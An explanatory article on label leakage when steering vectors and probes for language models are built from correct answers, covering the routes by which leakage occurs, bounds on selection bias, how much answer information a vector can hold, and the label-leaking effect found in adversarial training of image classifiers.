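# Label leakage when model interventions are built from correct answers

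## Interventions built from correct answers, and what counts as label leakage

Label leakage is an error in evaluating machine-learning methods in which a method, or the test that scores it, uses information about the correct answers that nobody would have in real use. The error has long occurred in ordinary prediction tasks, such as forecasting which patients will fall ill. A newer form occurs in research on language models, where researchers change a model's behaviour by intervening on its internal computations. They build many of these interventions from questions whose answers they already know. For example, a *steering vector* is a fixed list of numbers that researchers compute from correct and incorrect answers and add to the model's internal state while it runs. If that computation includes answers to the evaluation questions, any improvement in the score may come partly or wholly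 from those answers.

### One question through a steering experiment

For the quiz question "Which planet has the shortest year? (A) Venus (B) Mercury", the answer key records B. This record is the item's *label*. In some datasets the label marks a behaviour instead of a correct answer. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) uses a question that asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang, and the label marks the letter that shows the behaviour under study. The procedure is the same for both kinds of label.

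The experimenter writes a *contrastive pair*, two texts that differ in one respect. Both contain the same question and options, but one ends with "(B)" and the other with "(A)".

The model then reads both. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. A stack of processing steps, the *layers*, revises the list one after another, and the numbers at a given layer and token are the model's *activations* there. Llama 2 7B, the smaller of the two models that Panickssery and colleagues steered, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. The experimenter picks a layer and records the activations at the answer letter, once for the text ending in the correct letter and once for the other. Subtracting the second list from the first gives a difference for this question. Averaging such differences over N questions gives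 the steering vector:

v = (1/N) Σ [h(correct) − h(incorrect)]

Here h is the activations at the chosen layer and token. Suppose h has only two numbers, and the Mercury question gives (2, 5) for B and (1, 3) for A, a difference of (1, 2). If a second question gives a difference of (3, 0), the mean of the two differences is v = (2, 1).

To steer, the experimenter lets the model work on a question and replaces its activations h at the same layer with

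h + αv

where α sets the strength. With α = 0.5, activations of (4, 4) become (5, 4.5). A negative α pushes the other way. Details vary: Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every token after the user's prompt, whereas *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) adds it only at the last token. An earlier method, Activation Addition, used a single pair of prompts. The mean over many pairs has since become the usual choice, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) still adopts it as the simpler and well-supported construction.

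Finally, the experimenter scores the steered model against the answer key, reporting either its accuracy or the average probability it assigns to the labelled letter. Panickssery and colleagues tested the 13-billion-parameter model on 50 questions about corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The average probability of the corrigible letter was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with α = 1 and 0.45 with α = −1.

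The procedure has now used the label twice, in the order of subtraction and in the grading. The order of subtraction matters because Im and Li (2025) prove, in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, that among all fixed vectors, the mean difference minimises the average squared distance between each shifted incorrect-answer activation and its correct-answer partner. So v is the single shift that best moves the wrong answers in its own dataset towards the right ones, and a good score means something different if that dataset includes the test questions.

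Another kind of direction comes from a *probe*, a small classifier that uses activations to predict some property of the text, such as whether a statement in it is true. A linear probe computes w · h + b, where h is the activations and training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b. It returns "true" when the result is positive. Because w has as many entries as h, an experimenter can also add w to h as a steering vector. One version of Inference-Time Intervention, a method for making answers more truthful, does this. Probes need labels just as mean differences do, and the same precautions apply.

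### Training, validation and test items

The main precaution is to split the questions into three sets before doing anything else. Researchers build the vector or probe on the *training set* and choose settings such as the layer and the strength on the *validation set*, which some papers call a development set. They use the *test set* only to compute the final score. Im and Li choose α from six values between 0.5 and 3 on a validation set and report performance on a separate test set.

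When questions are scarce, researchers often use *cross-validation*. They split the data into, say, five parts, train on four, score on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been scored once. This lets them use every question for scoring without ever scoring a version of the method on questions it was trained on. Related questions have to stay in the same part, since a reworded copy of the Mercury question in the training parts would give away the answer.

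Five-fold cross-validation produces five slightly different vectors, which makes it hard to tell what one particular direction does. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) uses cross-validation with grouped items for its classification experiments, but a single split for its steering experiments. The split divides TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, into 200 questions for training a probe and 617 for testing the resulting direction. In Qwen2-7B, moving from the strongest negative push to the strongest positive one raised the rate of correct answers by 9.1 percentage points, compared with a change of −0.8 points for a random direction. The experiment used the answers to the 617 test questions to grade the output, not to fit the direction.

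### The definition of label leakage

*Leakage in data mining* (2012), an influential paper by Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". The target is whatever the method has to predict. Whether information is legitimate depends on the model's purpose, so the modeller has to state that purpose before anyone can judge. The paper's main safeguard is a "learn-predict separation", in which the method learns from examples with their targets attached and then predicts on cases whose targets it cannot access.

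UCSB Library's teaching page *Data leakage* defines leakage as the use in training of information that would not be available when the prediction is made. For steering, a working test is whether the information used to build the vector would be available when the model is used. Labels of training items, such as the answers to a few hundred old quiz questions, pass this test because whoever builds the vector has access to them. The label of the question under evaluation fails because someone who asks a deployed model about planets does not supply the answer.

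A medical example shows why the criterion refers to use rather than to the columns of a dataset. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, describe a study that predicted hypertension partly from whether patients took drugs for hypertension. The dataset included the drug record, but a new, undiagnosed patient would not have one, and the prediction is trivial for a patient already taking the drugs.

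Whether a label is admissible depends on the claim being made. *The Neighbour's Label* (2026) examines models that predict the next dialogue act (the function of an utterance, such as asking or agreeing). If the claim concerns dialogues the model has never seen, the labelled examples must exclude the whole test dialogue and any near-duplicates of it. If the claim concerns live use partway through a conversation, the labels of earlier utterances are admissible only if someone would have observed them by that point.

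If the data have timestamps, a program can enforce the criterion. In *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), which is about predicting student outcomes from course logs, the program notes the time of the latest record used in each group of input features and stops the run if that time is after the moment of prediction. Quiz questions have no such timestamps, so the nearest equivalent is to log which questions' labels each step of the experiment read.

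Label leakage is narrower than data leakage. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that relies on machine learning, counts normalising training and test data together as leakage, because information about the test inputs then enters training. This can also distort a result, but it is not label leakage because it does not reveal the correct answers.

### What label leakage is not

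Whether an intervention built from correct answers leaks labels depends on which examples the answers came from. Such an intervention needs labels, and using those from the training set is legitimate. For example, *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) uses the training split of a multiple-choice dataset to define a direction based only on whether answers were correct, then compares it with a matched random direction.

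A benchmark's presence in pretraining data is a separate problem. The model may have already seen the Mercury question and its answer in web text during pretraining. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, calls this parametric leakage, because the benchmark is stored in the model's weights, and notes that cleaning the dataset cannot remove it. This leakage also affects the unsteered model, so comparing scores with and without steering removes some of its effect, but perhaps not all, because a steering vector could make the model more likely to repeat memorised answers. Even then, the answers would come from the weights, not the vector.

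Overfitting is harder to distinguish from leakage, because the literature uses the two terms together. Kapoor and Narayanan list "no test set" first among their types of leakage and call it a textbook example of overfitting. A vector overfits when it reflects accidents of its training questions, and it then performs worse on fresh questions. A test on fresh questions measures this drop correctly. Leakage begins when the scoring questions are no longer fresh, so the score doesn't show the drop.

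A statistic in *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) illustrates the difference. It measures how far apart correct and incorrect activations lie along the steering vector, by dividing the distance between their means by their typical spread. Because it is calculated from the same activations used to build the vector, some separation will appear even in noise when there are few pairs and thousands of dimensions. The statistic can serve as a quick guide to which layer to try without using any test labels, but it would be misleading as evidence that the vector works on new questions. Poor results can also occur without leakage. DataEval's software documentation page *Data Leakage* notes that a hard task or a small training set is a real difficulty that involves no leakage.

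### The routes

In *item-level leakage*, the most direct route, the experimenter computes h(B) − h(A) from the Mercury question alone and adds it while the model answers that same question. The vector points from Venus to Mercury, and from the letter A to the letter B, because the experimenter used the answer key to decide which list to subtract from which. A separate vector for each test question is harmless if it is built without labels. *Nudging Hidden States* (2026), a study of models that take audio input, builds one from each test input with and without a prompt to reason step by step, and neither version contains an answer.

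In *pooled leakage*, the experimenter builds a shared vector from several hundred questions, including the Mercury question, and then scores the vector on those same questions. Each answer has less influence on the vector than it would alone, but it still contributes. Duplicates can cause the same problem even when the training and test sets are nominally separate, for instance if the test set includes the Mercury question and the training set includes "Which planet takes the least time to circle the Sun?" *Nudging Hidden States* avoids pooled leakage in its shared-vector version by building the vector from a separate collection of spoken questions that don't count toward the score.

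*Selection leakage* can occur even when the vector itself is free of leakage. If an experimenter tries 32 layers and six strengths on the test questions and reports the best of the 192 results, part of that result is luck that will not carry over to new questions. Panickssery and colleagues looked for the best layer by measuring effects on their 50 held-out test questions per behaviour. The harm is probably limited, because the effect peaked at similar layers for all seven behaviours, which is unlikely to happen by chance. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) instead selects layer, strength and sign on a held-out development set. Choosing the sign on the test set would also be leakage, because an experimenter who tries +v and −v and keeps the better one is using the test answers.

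Labels can also leak when the experimenter uses the correct answers to decide which questions to steer. The experimenter runs the unsteered model, checks its answers against the key, and steers only on the questions it got wrong. Steering can then fix wrong answers but cannot spoil correct ones. This hides a real harm, since *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) reports that steering made some correct answers wrong. To limit this, the paper decides when to steer with a classifier that estimates from early activations whether the model is about to fail, a method that can be used in practice. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.83, meaning that it ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success 83% of the time.

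Choosing the sign of the push separately for each question is a stronger version of the same thing. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), models had to report a bit, 0 or 1, and every trial received the same signed push. Pushing in one direction made truthful answers more likely when the truth was 1 and less likely when it was 0, and pushing in the other direction did the reverse. As the paper notes, a bias towards one answer could produce that pattern. If the experimenters had used the true bit to choose the sign of each push, the same bias would have looked like a gain in truthfulness on every trial. An intervention that depends on the answer key in this way is an *oracle intervention*. It can show how much a method that always chose the right sign might achieve, provided that the result is presented as a ceiling.

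All grading consults the answer key, so use of the answer *in scoring* is leakage only when the key is used to choose which output counts. Some scores also include the correct answer in their formula, which is still grading. For example, *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) pairs the correct option with an incorrect one, by default the non-target option with the highest probability under the unsteered model. An experimenter would leak the answer by steering the Mercury question at 20 strengths and marking it as solved if any of the 20 answers is B. With two options, even a vector of random numbers would do well under that rule, but a real user would have no way to tell which of the 20 answers to believe.

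Finally, leakage can occur through training. Suppose the experimenter uses the item-level vector to make the model write a confident explanation of why Mercury is correct, collects many such texts, and trains a second model on them. The second model is tested without the vector, so inspecting the test code would reveal no problem. But if the Mercury question is on the test, the model has already been trained on its answer. The procedure is another legitimate use of training labels if the collected texts concern only training questions.

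### When the vector contains the answer format

Scores can also mislead without label leakage, as defined here, when one letter is correct more often than the other. Suppose B is the correct letter for 70 of 100 training questions, all properly separated from the test set. If we treat the difference between the two letters, B minus A, as a fixed component of the activations, it is added 70 times and subtracted 30 times, so 0.4 of it remains in the mean. The steering vector then also pushes the model towards the letter B. If the test set leans towards B as well, accuracy can rise without the model getting any better at astronomy. Panickssery and colleagues did find that activations always separate by whether they come from "A" or "B", which they call "letter clustering".

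*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) builds vectors from a model's successes and failures at judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. On the contradiction items, the model had almost always output "contradiction" when it succeeded and "entailment" when it failed, so the difference between successes and failures was close to the difference between two output words. The paper calls this label contamination. The term is easily confused with label leakage, but no test answer went into the vector.

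Changing the *answer encoding*, which is how a test presents and scores its options, can detect this fault. Stricter data splits cannot, because the original split was already sound. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) fixes the vector, layer, position and strength before it evaluates any of the test encodings. Under such a protocol, the experimenter can list Mercury as option A and run the question again. If the vector only favoured the letter B, it will now push the model towards Venus, which is now option B.

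## How much answer information an intervention can carry: derivations

Some ways that answers leak into a steering result can raise the score much more than others. For a shared vector and for a choice of settings, a short calculation gives the size of the effect by working out what a useless method would score if it could use the test answers. For a vector built for a single question, experiments have measured how much text one vector can hold.

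### A shared vector that includes the test questions

Suppose an experimenter computes the difference between correct and incorrect activations for each of n questions, and these differences, δ₁ to δₙ, are pure noise, with each of their d entries drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The correct answers then have nothing in common, and a vector computed from the differences cannot help with new questions.

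The experimenter averages the differences anyway to get v, and uses v as a *readout*. This means multiplying each text's activations by v and taking the text with the higher result to be the correct one. The readout is right about question i whenever δᵢ · v is positive. Writing out the average gives

n(δᵢ · v) = δᵢ · δᵢ + Σ δᵢ · δⱼ

where the sum runs over the other n − 1 questions. The product δᵢ · δᵢ is the question's own contribution. It is a sum of d squares, so it is always positive and comes to about dσ². Each product with another question averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ²√d, and all n − 1 of them together have a standard deviation of σ²√(d(n − 1)). Dividing dσ² by this figure shows that the question's own contribution exceeds the noise from the others by

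√(d/(n − 1)) standard deviations.

With 4,096 numbers per activation and 400 questions, the mean is √(4,096/399) = 3.2 standard deviations above zero. A normal variable falls more than 3.2 standard deviations below its mean about once in 1,500 draws, so the readout is correct on about 99.9% of the questions used to build it. For a new question, the term δᵢ · δᵢ is missing, so the readout is correct half the time.

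Privacy researchers call this effect a tracing attack. *A Primer on Private Statistics* (2020) describes a version in which an attacker has one person's data and must decide whether that person was in the sample behind a published statistic. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) did something similar with genetic markers in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*. They identified people whose DNA made up less than 0.1% of a mixture, which is a smaller share than one question among 400 (0.25%).

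The figure of 99.9% depends on the assumption that noise is equally strong in all 4,096 dimensions. In real models a few directions often account for most of the variation. The formula still holds if the *participation ratio* replaces d. This is (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λs are the variances along the separate directions, and it counts how many equally active dimensions would give the same spread. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, measured roughly 10 to 25 effective dimensions out of 768 in the middle layers of small models of the GPT-2 type. Larger models vary. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that one or two directions explain 50–90% of the variance in the middle layers of some models, whereas Llama-3-8B needs hundreds at every depth. The choice makes a large difference to the result:

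| Questions in the vector | Readout accuracy on them, 4,096 effective dimensions | Readout accuracy on them, 25 effective dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | over 99.9% | 76% |
| 400 | 99.9% | 60% |
| 4,000 | 84% | 53% |
| 40,000 | 63% | 51% |

These measurements describe activations, and the differences between paired answers may spread over more or fewer dimensions. An experimenter can measure the effect of reusing the pairs by randomly swapping the correct and incorrect texts within each pair, rebuilding the vector, and testing it on the same pairs. Any separation above 50% is due to the reuse.

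A near-duplicate of a test question gives an advantage in proportion to its similarity to that question. Suppose a test question is left out of the vector but a reworded copy is included, and the noise in their differences has a correlation of 0.5. The advantage is then half of 3.2 standard deviations, or 1.6, and the readout still gets about 95% of such questions right.

A trained probe fits reused questions even more closely than a mean does. If the differences from 4,000 questions in 4,096 dimensions are noise, they are linearly independent, so some set of weights classifies all of them correctly, whereas the mean classifies 84% correctly. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that with fewer examples than dimensions, a logistic probe tends towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between the two classes as its penalty approaches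 zero. If the differences are pure noise, that gap is due entirely to chance in the sample.

### Why the same vector inflates steering less

A readout multiplies v by the current question's activations, which in effect picks out that question's own contribution to the average. Steering adds the same αv for every question, so the operation doesn't select any one question's contribution.

To put numbers on this, let gᵢ be the gradient for question i, a list of how strongly each activation affects the log-odds of the correct answer. For small shifts, steering changes those log-odds by α(gᵢ · v), and the question's own share of the change is α(gᵢ · δᵢ)/n. In the readout, the noise δᵢ met an exact copy of itself. Here it meets gᵢ, which resembles δᵢ only so far as the two point the same way. If c is the cosine of the angle between them, the advantage shrinks to

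c√(d/(n − 1)).

With c = 0.1 and the earlier numbers, it is 0.32, so v pushes 63% of the reused questions in the right direction instead of 99.9%.

The push is also weak. Suppose a vector built from one question alone raises the log-odds of its correct answer by 4, which takes a probability of 50% to 98%. In an average over 400 questions, with α = 1, that question's share raises the log-odds by 0.01 and the probability from 50% to 50.25%. Noise mostly cancels in an average, so v is a twentieth as long as a single difference. An experimenter who rescales v to that length multiplies the share's effect by 20, which raises the log-odds by 0.2 and the probability to 55%. Here, leakage raises the steered score by up to five points and the readout by almost 50. The value of 4 is an assumption, but the ratio between one question's full effect and the effect of its share in the average doesn't depend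 on it. That ratio is n without rescaling and √n with it.

Im and Li's proof uses the squared distance between shifted incorrect activations and their correct partners, which behaves the same way. If the differences are pure noise, adding v reduces this distance by a fraction 1/n for the questions in the average and increases it by 1/n for new ones. With 400 questions, the change is only 0.25% in either direction, even though the same vector's readout looked almost perfect.

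In *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, Jumle (2026) tested how much specific content a fixed shift can deliver. Jumle recorded how a sentence such as "My dog's name is Pepper" changed the late-layer activations of two Qwen3.5 models, stored the change as a vector, and added it back in a later conversation without the sentence. At most 15% of replies used the fact cleanly, compared with 96–98% when the sentence was in the prompt. Jumle's explanation is that attention recomputes the sentence's effect for each new question, while a stored shift is one average of those effects and keeps only what is common to all questions. On yes/no questions about the facts, the shift at α = 2 in the larger model produced a label bias toward "yes", which gains nothing on a balanced test. It raised the margin for the correct answer by 0.78 when that answer was "yes" and lowered it by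 0.73 when it was "no".

Even without leakage, a good readout is weak evidence of good steering. Sadeghi and Becker built a series of directions ranging from that of a classifier that adjusts for the spread within each class to the plain mean difference, and evaluated all of them on held-out data. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing. A separation of 99.9% on reused questions is therefore little evidence of either the readout's accuracy on new questions or the effect of adding the vector.

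### Choosing the best of many settings

To estimate the size of selection leakage, suppose an experimenter tries 100 settings of layer and strength, all with a true accuracy of 50% and independent errors. On n questions, each measured accuracy has a standard deviation of √(0.25/n). For 817 questions, the size of TruthfulQA, this is 1.75 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best setting looks 4.4 points better than it is. On 81 questions, the standard deviation is 5.6 points, and the best setting looks about 14 points better than it is.

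A bound on this bias takes three steps. Let Xₖ be the measured accuracy of setting k minus its true accuracy, with m settings in all. For any positive number t,

exp(t E[max X]) ≤ E[exp(t max X)] ≤ Σ E[exp(tXₖ)] ≤ m exp(t²/8n).

The inequality on the left is Jensen's, which holds because the exponential curve bends upwards. The middle one holds because the largest of several positive numbers cannot exceed their sum. The one on the right is Hoeffding's lemma, which limits how widely an average of n scores between 0 and 1 can stray. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

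E[max X] ≤ (ln m)/t + t/8n,

and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(8n ln m), where it equals

√(ln m / 2n).

For 100 settings, the bound is 5.3 points on 817 questions and 17 points on 81 questions. The derivation does not assume that the settings are independent or equally good.

The number of settings affects the bound much less than the number of questions does, because only its logarithm enters the formula. Going from 100 settings to the 192 combinations of 32 layers and six strengths raises the bound on 817 questions from 5.3 to 5.7 points. By the same formula, an average bias of ten points would take more than 12 million settings on 817 questions, but the bound allows it with only six settings on 81 questions.

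Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, generalised the bound from counting settings to measuring information. They consider an analyst who computes many statistics and reports one. If each statistic has noise of scale σ, the average bias of the reported one is at most

σ√(2I),

where I is the mutual information between the choice and the values of the statistics, which measures how far the choice depends on their noise. For accuracy on n questions σ is 1/(2√n), and the bound becomes √(I/2n). The information can never exceed ln m, and putting I = ln m gives back the bound above. But it can be much lower:

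- If the experimenter fixes the setting in advance, or picks it on separate validation questions, I is zero and so is the bias.
- If one setting is truly much better than the rest, it wins whatever the noise does. The choice then reveals little about the noise, and in Russo and Zou's simulations with 1,000 candidates the bias fell as the true advantage of one of them grew.
- If the experimenter selects on a statistic that is unrelated to the reported one, the bias also vanishes. Their example is picking the variable with the highest variance and reporting its mean, which is unbiased for normally distributed data.
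- Reporting the average of the ten best settings out of 100 does not help much. The bound becomes √(ln(100/10)/2n), or 3.8 points on 817 questions.

Related work derives similar limits using other measures. *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (2016) credits Dwork and colleagues with proving that it is safe to run further analyses on the same data after one whose output has a short description. The same group introduced max-information, a worst-case measure related to mutual information. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) summarizes this literature as showing that limiting the information revealed by earlier stages of an analysis controls the bias of later ones.

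Neighbouring layers and strengths mostly get the same questions right, so their scores are correlated, and choosing the highest score adds less bias than it would if the settings were independent. If every pair of settings has a correlation ρ, the shared part of the noise moves all scores together without favouring any, so the expected bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller et al., 2019) compared 66 image classifiers and found that two of them were on average both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% that independent mistakes would give. Classifiers from a large random search over training settings were also very similar. If 100 steering settings each had 50% accuracy and every pair agreed in this sense on 85% of questions, ρ would be 0.7, and the bias on 817 questions would fall from 4.4 to 2.4 points.

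Adaptive choices, by contrast, can increase the bias. The bound assumes that the experimenter lists the candidates before seeing any test scores. Mania and colleagues note that an analyst who uses earlier scores to construct later candidates can reach a bias of the order of √(m/n), without the logarithm. For example, someone could take 100 random answer sheets for 817 two-option questions, reverse those that score below half, and let the sheets vote on each question. The vote would score about 61%, although the original answers were random. An experimenter who tests 100 parts of a model one by one on the test questions and then steers all the parts that helped is doing something close to this. In practice the bias usually stays far below the worst case, and Mania and colleagues suggest similarity among the candidates as one reason.

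Experiments with language models find the bias too. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts on the MMLU-Pro benchmark and found that the winner's score can be optimistic enough to change which system looks worth deploying. To correct for this, they repeatedly split the questions, weight the candidates on one part and score them on the other. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), systems revised themselves for 19 generations and kept the revisions that scored well. Their estimated gains were too high by 10.8 points on average with the smallest selection set, and by 6.1 and 1.8 points with larger ones. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) argues that the same effect inflates the top scores on public leaderboards.

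### How much one vector can hold

The answer to a two-option question is one bit of information, and the answer to a four-option question is two. A vector built for a single question can hold far more than two bits.

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, looked for vectors that would make a model produce a particular sentence. They used the 117-million-parameter GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 768 numbers per activation. For each target sentence, they started with a random vector, added it to the activations, and adjusted it by gradient descent to maximise the probability of the sentence, keeping the model's weights fixed. To test a vector, they gave the model only that vector and a start marker, then generated text by always taking the most probable next token. The targets were 64 sentences from each of four sources (film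 dialogue, books, news and Wikipedia), ranging from 5 to 128 words long.

They measured recovery with BLEU-4, which scores the overlap of word sequences up to four words long, with 100 for a perfect match. The layer made most of the difference:

| Where the vector enters | At every token | At the first token only |
|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | 33.99 | not listed |
| Layer 6, after self-attention | 100.0 | 99.80 |
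| Layer 7, after the feed-forward step | 100.0 | 99.25 |
| All layers | 100.0 | 91.72 |
| Just before the output | 6.72 | not listed |

For 63 of the 64 book sentences, all eight random starting points led to a vector that recovered the sentence perfectly. Smaller vectors scored lower, at 83.29 for 384 numbers and 43.43 for 192.

A vector of 768 numbers at 16 bits each holds 1,536 bytes, while Subramani and colleagues estimate that a 128-word text takes only 896 bytes. The vector's capacity is therefore less surprising than the model's ability to decode it. Recovery was lower for sentences with shuffled words and lowest for random tokens, so the model supplies part of each sentence from the patterns of English it has learned.

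Later work encoded much longer texts in trained vectors placed in front of the text as extra input tokens. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, set an upper limit of d × b / log₂|V| tokens for a vector of d entries with b bits each and a vocabulary of size |V|. For 2,048 entries of 16 bits and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, this is about 1,931 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 1,568 tokens of a book, or 792 tokens of randomly chosen words, from one vector. To separate the vector's contribution from the model's, they measured how much the vector reduced uncertainty about the text. It removed about 4,900 bits for books and 4,500 for random words, or roughly 7% of the 65,536 bits in 4,096 numbers. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, got hundreds of accurate tokens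 from two trained vectors in a single pass through the model.

The record of 1,568 tokens needs correcting because it came from a lenient test. Kuratov and colleagues counted a text as recovered at 99% accuracy and gave the model the true preceding tokens at every step. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found that the remaining errors tend to fall on the first two tokens, so a model that continues from its own output gets the rest wrong too. With 1,568 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.96% under the lenient test and 40% when continuing from its own output. Their method lengthens the text token by token and stops when it can no longer recover the text perfectly. It reached 1,438 tokens on average, or about 4,400 bits, so the capacity holds under the stricter test. However, the vectors lowered the model's accuracy on other tasks, even with the original text still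 in the prompt.

All of these vectors are optimised towards a known text, whereas a contrastive vector comes from one subtraction. Jumle's stored facts are closer to the contrastive vector. At α = 2, between 86% and 89% of replies mentioned the fact without using it properly, mostly by repeating the word in a loop. This is a failure in a conversation, but a multiple-choice test that only compares the probabilities of the answer options would not detect the loop and might well mark the item as correct.

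One shared vector has enough bits to hold the answers to a whole test, since 4,400 bits would cover the answers to 817 two-option questions five times over. Retrieving them is harder, because the same vector has to produce the right answer to each question. *Memory Tokens* (2025), which also reproduces exact texts, trains a new vector for every text. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) proves that the number of input–output pairs a trained prompt can reliably store grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length divided by the length of each pair, and a single vector is the shortest possible prompt. Still, training a shared vector on test answers is riskier than averaging differences. The first training step adds up the gradients gᵢ, so each question's gradient is matched with an exact copy of itself, as in the readout, and c in the earlier formula becomes 1.

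### The routes in order of capacity

Russo and Zou also apply their bound to labels directly. For a classifier, the expected gap between its error on the n labels it used and its true error is at most √(I/(2n)), where I is now the information that its predictions contain about those labels. This allows all the routes to be compared on one scale. The table assumes 817 two-option questions with balanced, independent answers, and a method with a true accuracy of 50%.

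| Route | Answer information available | Possible gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| A separate vector for each question, built from its answer | 817 bits | up to 50 |
| Training on texts that state the test answers | 817 bits | up to 50 |
| The answer key sets the sign for each question, or decides which to steer | 817 bits | up to 50 |
| A shared mean vector as a readout | close to 817 bits with 4,096 effective dimensions | 49, or 7 with 25 effective dimensions |
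| The best of 100 independent settings | 6.6 bits | 4.4 |
| A shared mean vector for steering | a small share of each answer | 0.1, or 3.5 after rescaling |

The last row still assumes that a question's own vector would raise its log-odds by 4. A shared vector trained on the test answers would rank higher. For the other routes, the share of the 50 points gained depends on the intervention. For example, if a random vector flips 20% of the model's answers and the experimenter applies it only where the model was wrong, accuracy rises from 50% to 60%.

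The bottom of the ranking depends on the number of test questions. With 81 questions, selection adds 14 points and the rescaled shared vector adds 11. Both effects can inflate the result when an experimenter builds the vector and picks the layer on the same questions.

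## Experiments that give or withhold the true answer

Measuring how much a leak adds to a score takes an experiment, because a calculation can only put a limit on what it might add. The clearest experiments run the same procedure with and without the true answer, so that the difference between the scores can be traced to the answer. Researchers have done this, or something close to it, with image classifiers, methods that explain predictions, and model editing, which changes the answer a language model gives to a particular question. All of this work uses changes built from known answers, though none of it uses steering vectors.

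### Adversarial images

An *adversarial example* is an image that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make a classifier mislabel it. Adversarial training aims to make classifiers resist such images by mixing them, with their correct labels, into the training data. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, did this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that a common way of altering the images revealed the correct labels to the classifier.

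The method in question, the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), turns an image X into

X_adv = X + ε sign(∇J(X, y_true)).

J is the classifier's loss, which is high when the classifier gives the true label y_true a low probability. The gradient ∇J shows whether raising each colour value in the image would raise or lower the loss. FGSM keeps only the signs of the gradient and moves each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, by ε in the direction of its sign. This should make the image harder to classify, but the pattern of signs depends on the image's true label because y_true is in the formula.

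For comparison, Kurakin and colleagues used a step that needs no label. It moves the image towards y_LL, the class that the network itself considers least likely:

X_adv = X − ε sign(∇J(X, y_LL)).

They trained one network with each method for 150,000 steps, replacing half the images in every training batch with altered ones. They then tested each network on 50,000 separate images, altered in the same way as its training images. The table gives the percentage that each network classified correctly.

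| Alteration used in training and testing | Unaltered images | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, with the true label | 76.6 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 88.7 | 87.0 |
| Step towards the least likely class, no label | 77.3 | 72.8 | 73.1 | 73.4 | 72.0 |

The attack was meant to lower accuracy but raised it by 12 points, an effect Kurakin and colleagues called *label leaking*. They attribute it to the attack's single step, which makes a simple, predictable change that the network can learn to recognise. During training, the network is shown many FGSM patterns together with the labels that produced them, so it can learn to infer the label from the pattern instead of the photograph.

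Kurakin and colleagues define label leakage for each image: a label has leaked if the network correctly classifies the version altered with the true label but misclassifies a corresponding version altered without it. Counting leaks this way can reveal ones that overall accuracy hides. When they rechecked an older adversarially trained classifier for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they found up to 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images. Nobody had noticed because the attack still caused more errors than the leak corrected, so accuracy fell as expected. A steering study that reports only overall accuracy could also miss a small leak.

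In their most closely matched comparison, Kurakin and colleagues trained two networks that differed only in the label used to compute their FGSM training images. The first used the true label, as ordinary FGSM does, and the second used the class that the network predicted. After 90,000 training steps, they tested both on ordinary FGSM images with ε = 8. The first network got 85.3% right, compared with 74.9% on unaltered images. The second got 40.9%, compared with 76.4% on unaltered images. A network with no adversarial training got 37.9% on the FGSM images. Leakage may not explain the whole 44-point gap between the first two networks, because training on ordinary FGSM images may also have made the first more robust. But the second had clearly not learned to infer the label from the pattern, even though the test images contained that pattern.

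In principle, too, predicted labels are safe, because the network computes them from the image alone. An alteration built from a predicted label therefore contains no information about the true label that was not already in the image.

The effect also vanished with an iterative attack, which takes many small FGSM steps, recomputing the gradient and using the true label each time. Kurakin and colleagues suppose that its output is too varied for the network to recognise. In one test, a network trained on the label-free single step got 77.4% of unaltered images right but only 23.5% of iteratively altered ones at ε = 8. A label in the computation therefore inflates the score only if the model can use it.

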